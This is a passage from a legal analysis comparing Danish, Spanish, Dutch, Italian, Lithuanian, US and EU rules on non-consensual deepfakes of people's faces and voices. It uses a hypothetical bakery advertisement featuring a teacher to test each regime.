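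Valk concludes that a neighbouring right suits performers only slightly better than everyone else. He prefers strong control for performers who want to refuse AI imitations. For those who want to allow them, he prefers a "residual remuneration right", which would let performers such as Emil claim payment even after licensing.

### Personality rights

Spain has protected honour, privacy and image in one statute since 1982. The statute treats using someone's name, voice or image for advertising without consent as an unlawful intrusion, whether the person is famous or not. People can withdraw consent at any time, but may have to compensate the other party. The Danish solution for section 73a is similar. In July 2026 the Spanish government approved a bill on the same three rights.

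The bread video would be a simple case under the 1982 statute. The teacher would have to show that the bakery used her face and voice in an advertisement without her agreement, but not that anyone took the video for a real recording. A large "made with AI" label would therefore not help the bakery, whereas in Denmark it might take the video outside section 73a. She would have to go to court to get an order or compensation, and a Spanish court has no fixed number of hours in which to decide.

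The Dutch portrait right, a personality right, has traditionally covered pictures and, read narrowly, does not cover a cloned voice. Valk reports that France's highest court for civil cases extended the French equivalent to voices on 24 June 2026. Valk and the Dutch copyright committee would rather have parliament extend the Dutch right than leave it to the courts. They propose replacing the word "portrait" in the statute with "perceptible personal characteristic". This would be a much smaller change than creating a new neighbouring right, and it would help people with well-known voices, such as Henrik, the football coach.

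Data protection law already gives people throughout the EU similar rights. According to Wolters Kluwer, they can object to a deepfake, demand its erasure and seek compensation for actual damage. In February 2026, the Dutch data protection authority and 60 others around the world called for proactive enforcement against deepfakes.

A recent judgment may strengthen this route. In *Russmedia* (December 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that the operator of an online marketplace could not use the liability exemption for hosts to escape its own duties under the GDPR. Valk considers a broad reading possible, under which other platforms could not simply rely on the exemption either. That would help the teacher against a platform in Ireland, where the GDPR applies but section 73a does not. It is too early to know how broadly courts will read the judgment.

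### Criminal offences

Lithuania is considering a narrow offence. On 15 September 2026 the Social Democrat Birutė Vėsaitė presented a bill to the Seimas, the parliament, that would set a prison sentence of up to one year for making, altering or sharing realistic sexual images, video or sound of another person without consent. After the presentation, 104 members voted for the bill, 2 voted against and 6 abstained, according to Lrytas' *Seimas spręs dėl atsakomybės už reputacinę žalą darančio seksualinio skaitmeninio turinio platinimą* (2026). The bill then went to the committee on legal affairs.

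The liberal Simonas Kairys asked why the bill singled out artificial intelligence and how it would treat drawings or animation. Vėsaitė replied that it covers all tools for generating digital content. The bill's wording supports her, but it covers only material that people could mistake for real, so most drawings would be excluded, as they are in Denmark.

This kind of offence would help a victim like Marie Watson more than section 73a, because it applies before anybody publishes the picture and carries a punishment. But Danish criminal law already covers making such material. The Lithuanian bill would not help with the bread video.

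Italy has a wider offence that isn't limited to sexual material. Lombardo (2026), in *A new sense of self*, describes its Law 132 of 2025, which provides for one to five years in prison for deepfakes that cause unjust harm. Whether a friendly bread advertisement harms the teacher unjustly is debatable, though she could argue that the bakery deprived her of a fee. Even if she is right, a year in prison would be absurdly harsh. The offence fits much better if somebody uses her face to sell fake medicine and her pupils' parents lose money.

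France has had its own offence for AI imitations of people since 2024. In Belgium, Almaci's *Proposition de loi modifiant le Code de droit économique* proposes to strengthen the protection of "digital likenesses" in both economic and criminal law. Combining the two makes sense, since a baker who uses someone's likeness to sell bread hardly deserves the same treatment as a fraudster who uses it to sell medicine.

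Countries do not always need a new offence to punish deepfakes. Valk notes that in 2023 an Amsterdam court found that spreading a sexual deepfake was punishable under an existing Dutch provision on sexual privacy.

The practical advantage of criminal law is that the police can try to identify the person behind an anonymous account, if they think the case is worth their time.

### Duties on companies

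The 48-hour removal deadline in the American Take It Down Act applies only to intimate images. It would greatly help somebody whose fake nude is spreading through a school, but it would not cover the bread video.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires labels instead of removal. The provider of an AI system must mark its output in a machine-readable way, and anyone who uses the system to make a deepfake must disclose it. In June 2026 the Commission published the final code of practice on how to do this, and guidelines followed on 20 July.

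The disclosure duty would apply to the bakery, because it used the system for business, but not to a pupil who made a video purely for fun, because the AI Act excludes personal, non-professional use. The bakery would have to disclose the deepfake even if the teacher had agreed to the advertisement, and a labelled video would satisfy Article 50 even if she had refused. National authorities supervise the duty, and the teacher can complain to them. But the Act has no mechanism for removing an individual deepfake from the internet, as Karanovic & Partners' *Denmark's proposed copyright law amendments to deal with deepfake misuse* notes.

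The Commission's guidelines settle whose impression counts, which the Danish ministry left open. Valk reports that the assessment must consider the different people who might see the material, especially if they include children, older people or others with weaker digital skills, rather than a hypothetical average person. A Danish court could borrow this approach for section 73a. A video that no teenager would believe might then still count as realistic if it circulates among pensioners. Satirists would have reason to object, because there is nearly always someone who takes satire for the real thing.

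On 7 May 2026 the European Parliament and the EU member states provisionally agreed to go beyond labels and ban AI systems that generate sexual or intimate content of people without their consent. The ban would start on 2 December 2026. It would apply to the tools themselves, such as "nudifier" apps, which section 73a mostly does not cover.

### The bread video in each system

| | Who it protects | What requires consent | Enforcement and speed | Bread video |
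|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark: L 49 (pending) | Everyone, until 50 years after death | Publishing a realistic digital imitation | Reports to platforms and civil courts; no fixed deadline | Covered, unless clearly labelled |
| Netherlands: Dral's draft | Everyone, until 70 years after death | Making or publishing an AI deepfake | Civil and criminal courts; no fixed deadline | Covered |
| Cyprus: law of March 2026 | Everyone, until 50 years after death | Publishing an AI deepfake | Civil and criminal courts | Covered |
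| Spain: statute of 1982 (new bill approved by the government in July 2026) | Everyone | Using a name, voice or image in advertising, among other things | Civil courts; no fixed deadline | Covered, even if labelled |
| Italy: law of 2025 | Victims of unjust harm | Spreading a harmful deepfake | Criminal courts | Doubtful |
| Lithuania: bill of 2026 (in committee) | Everyone | Making or sharing realistic sexual content | Criminal courts | Not covered |
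| United States: Take It Down Act | People in intimate images | Publishing intimate images | Platforms must remove them within 48 hours | Not covered |
| EU: Article 50 of the AI Act | Mainly viewers | Nothing, but deepfakes need a label | National authorities; no removal procedure | Lawful if labelled |

Denmark's bill adds fairly little if a known bakery publishes the video. Danish marketing rules already forbid a business to use the teacher's picture without permission, and like the Spanish statute, they apply whether or not viewers are deceived. If the bakery has labelled the video, these rules support the teacher's claim better than the bill does, so the teacher's lawyer should cite them as well.

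The bill adds more protection when the publisher isn't a business. Suppose a customer who loves the bread makes and posts the same video without being paid. The marketing rules no longer apply, the video isn't insulting, and a prosecutor would have trouble calling it improper. The Spanish rule on advertising would also be harder to use. Section 73a would still apply, because it requires neither a commercial purpose nor an insult. The Dutch and Cypriot rules would also cover the video, but only if the customer used AI to make it.

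If an anonymous seller uses her face to advertise slimming pills, none of these systems works very well. A civil claim needs an identifiable defendant, and a seller who is already breaking the law will ignore a labelling requirement. Section 73a gives her clear grounds to report the advert to the platform, which is probably her quickest remedy, but the seller can post a new version the next morning. An offence that the police investigate would be more effective against him, at least if he is somewhere they can reach him.

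These judgements are hard to check against results, because the best-known removal figure is about music. Sony had removed 135,000 deepfakes of its artists' music, according to a BBC report of March 2026 that Valk cites. That is evidence of what a large company with its own staff and contacts at the platforms can do without a Danish-style right, but we can infer very little from it about how a teacher with one report and no staff would fare.

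### Towards an EU-wide rule?

Denmark promoted its approach while it held the presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2025. Ministers from every member state except Hungary, and from five other European countries, signed a declaration that people must be protected against digital replicas of their personal characteristics made without consent. Karttunen writes that the Danish culture minister reported that Ireland intended to follow the planned Danish rules.

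Irish support would help Danes more than support from most other countries, because many platforms have their European head offices in Ireland. If Irish law had an equivalent of section 73a, a platform based there could no longer argue that it would not be liable under its home country's law. But so far there is only an announced intention, not a bill, and the declaration doesn't commit anyone to using copyright law. When Denmark asked the other governments about protecting image, voice and likeness, several replied that the problem goes beyond copyright.

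Karttunen suggests that the Danish initiative may show the need for a new EU-wide category of illegal content. This would fit the Digital Services Act well, since platforms would apply one definition across the EU instead of one in Denmark, another in Cyprus and none in Sweden. A video blocked for viewers in Aarhus would be blocked for viewers in Malmö at the same time. The new category would also avoid the dispute about whether a face belongs in copyright law, because content can be illegal without anyone owning a right in it.

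Some supporters want the EU to build on the Danish text. Writing in the Irish Examiner in October 2026, Karen Rønde called the proposal a valuable starting point for Europe, arguing that people should not lose control over their identities just because impersonation has become cheap and convincing. Wolters Kluwer draws nearly the opposite lesson from Cyprus, arguing that national rights of this kind fragment EU copyright law and that a common European rule should start from dignity rather than property. Valk would also prefer common EU rules on personal characteristics.

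The most concrete opening for EU-wide protection is the Commission's review of the 2019 copyright directive. Valk reports that the call for evidence lists the spread of deepfakes of performers as one of the central problems. A call for evidence comes before any legislative proposal, so a new directive would be years away even if the Commission decided to write one. It might also cover only performers. In that case, the singer Freja could have an AI song removed in all member states, but the teacher would still depend on whichever national law applied to her video.
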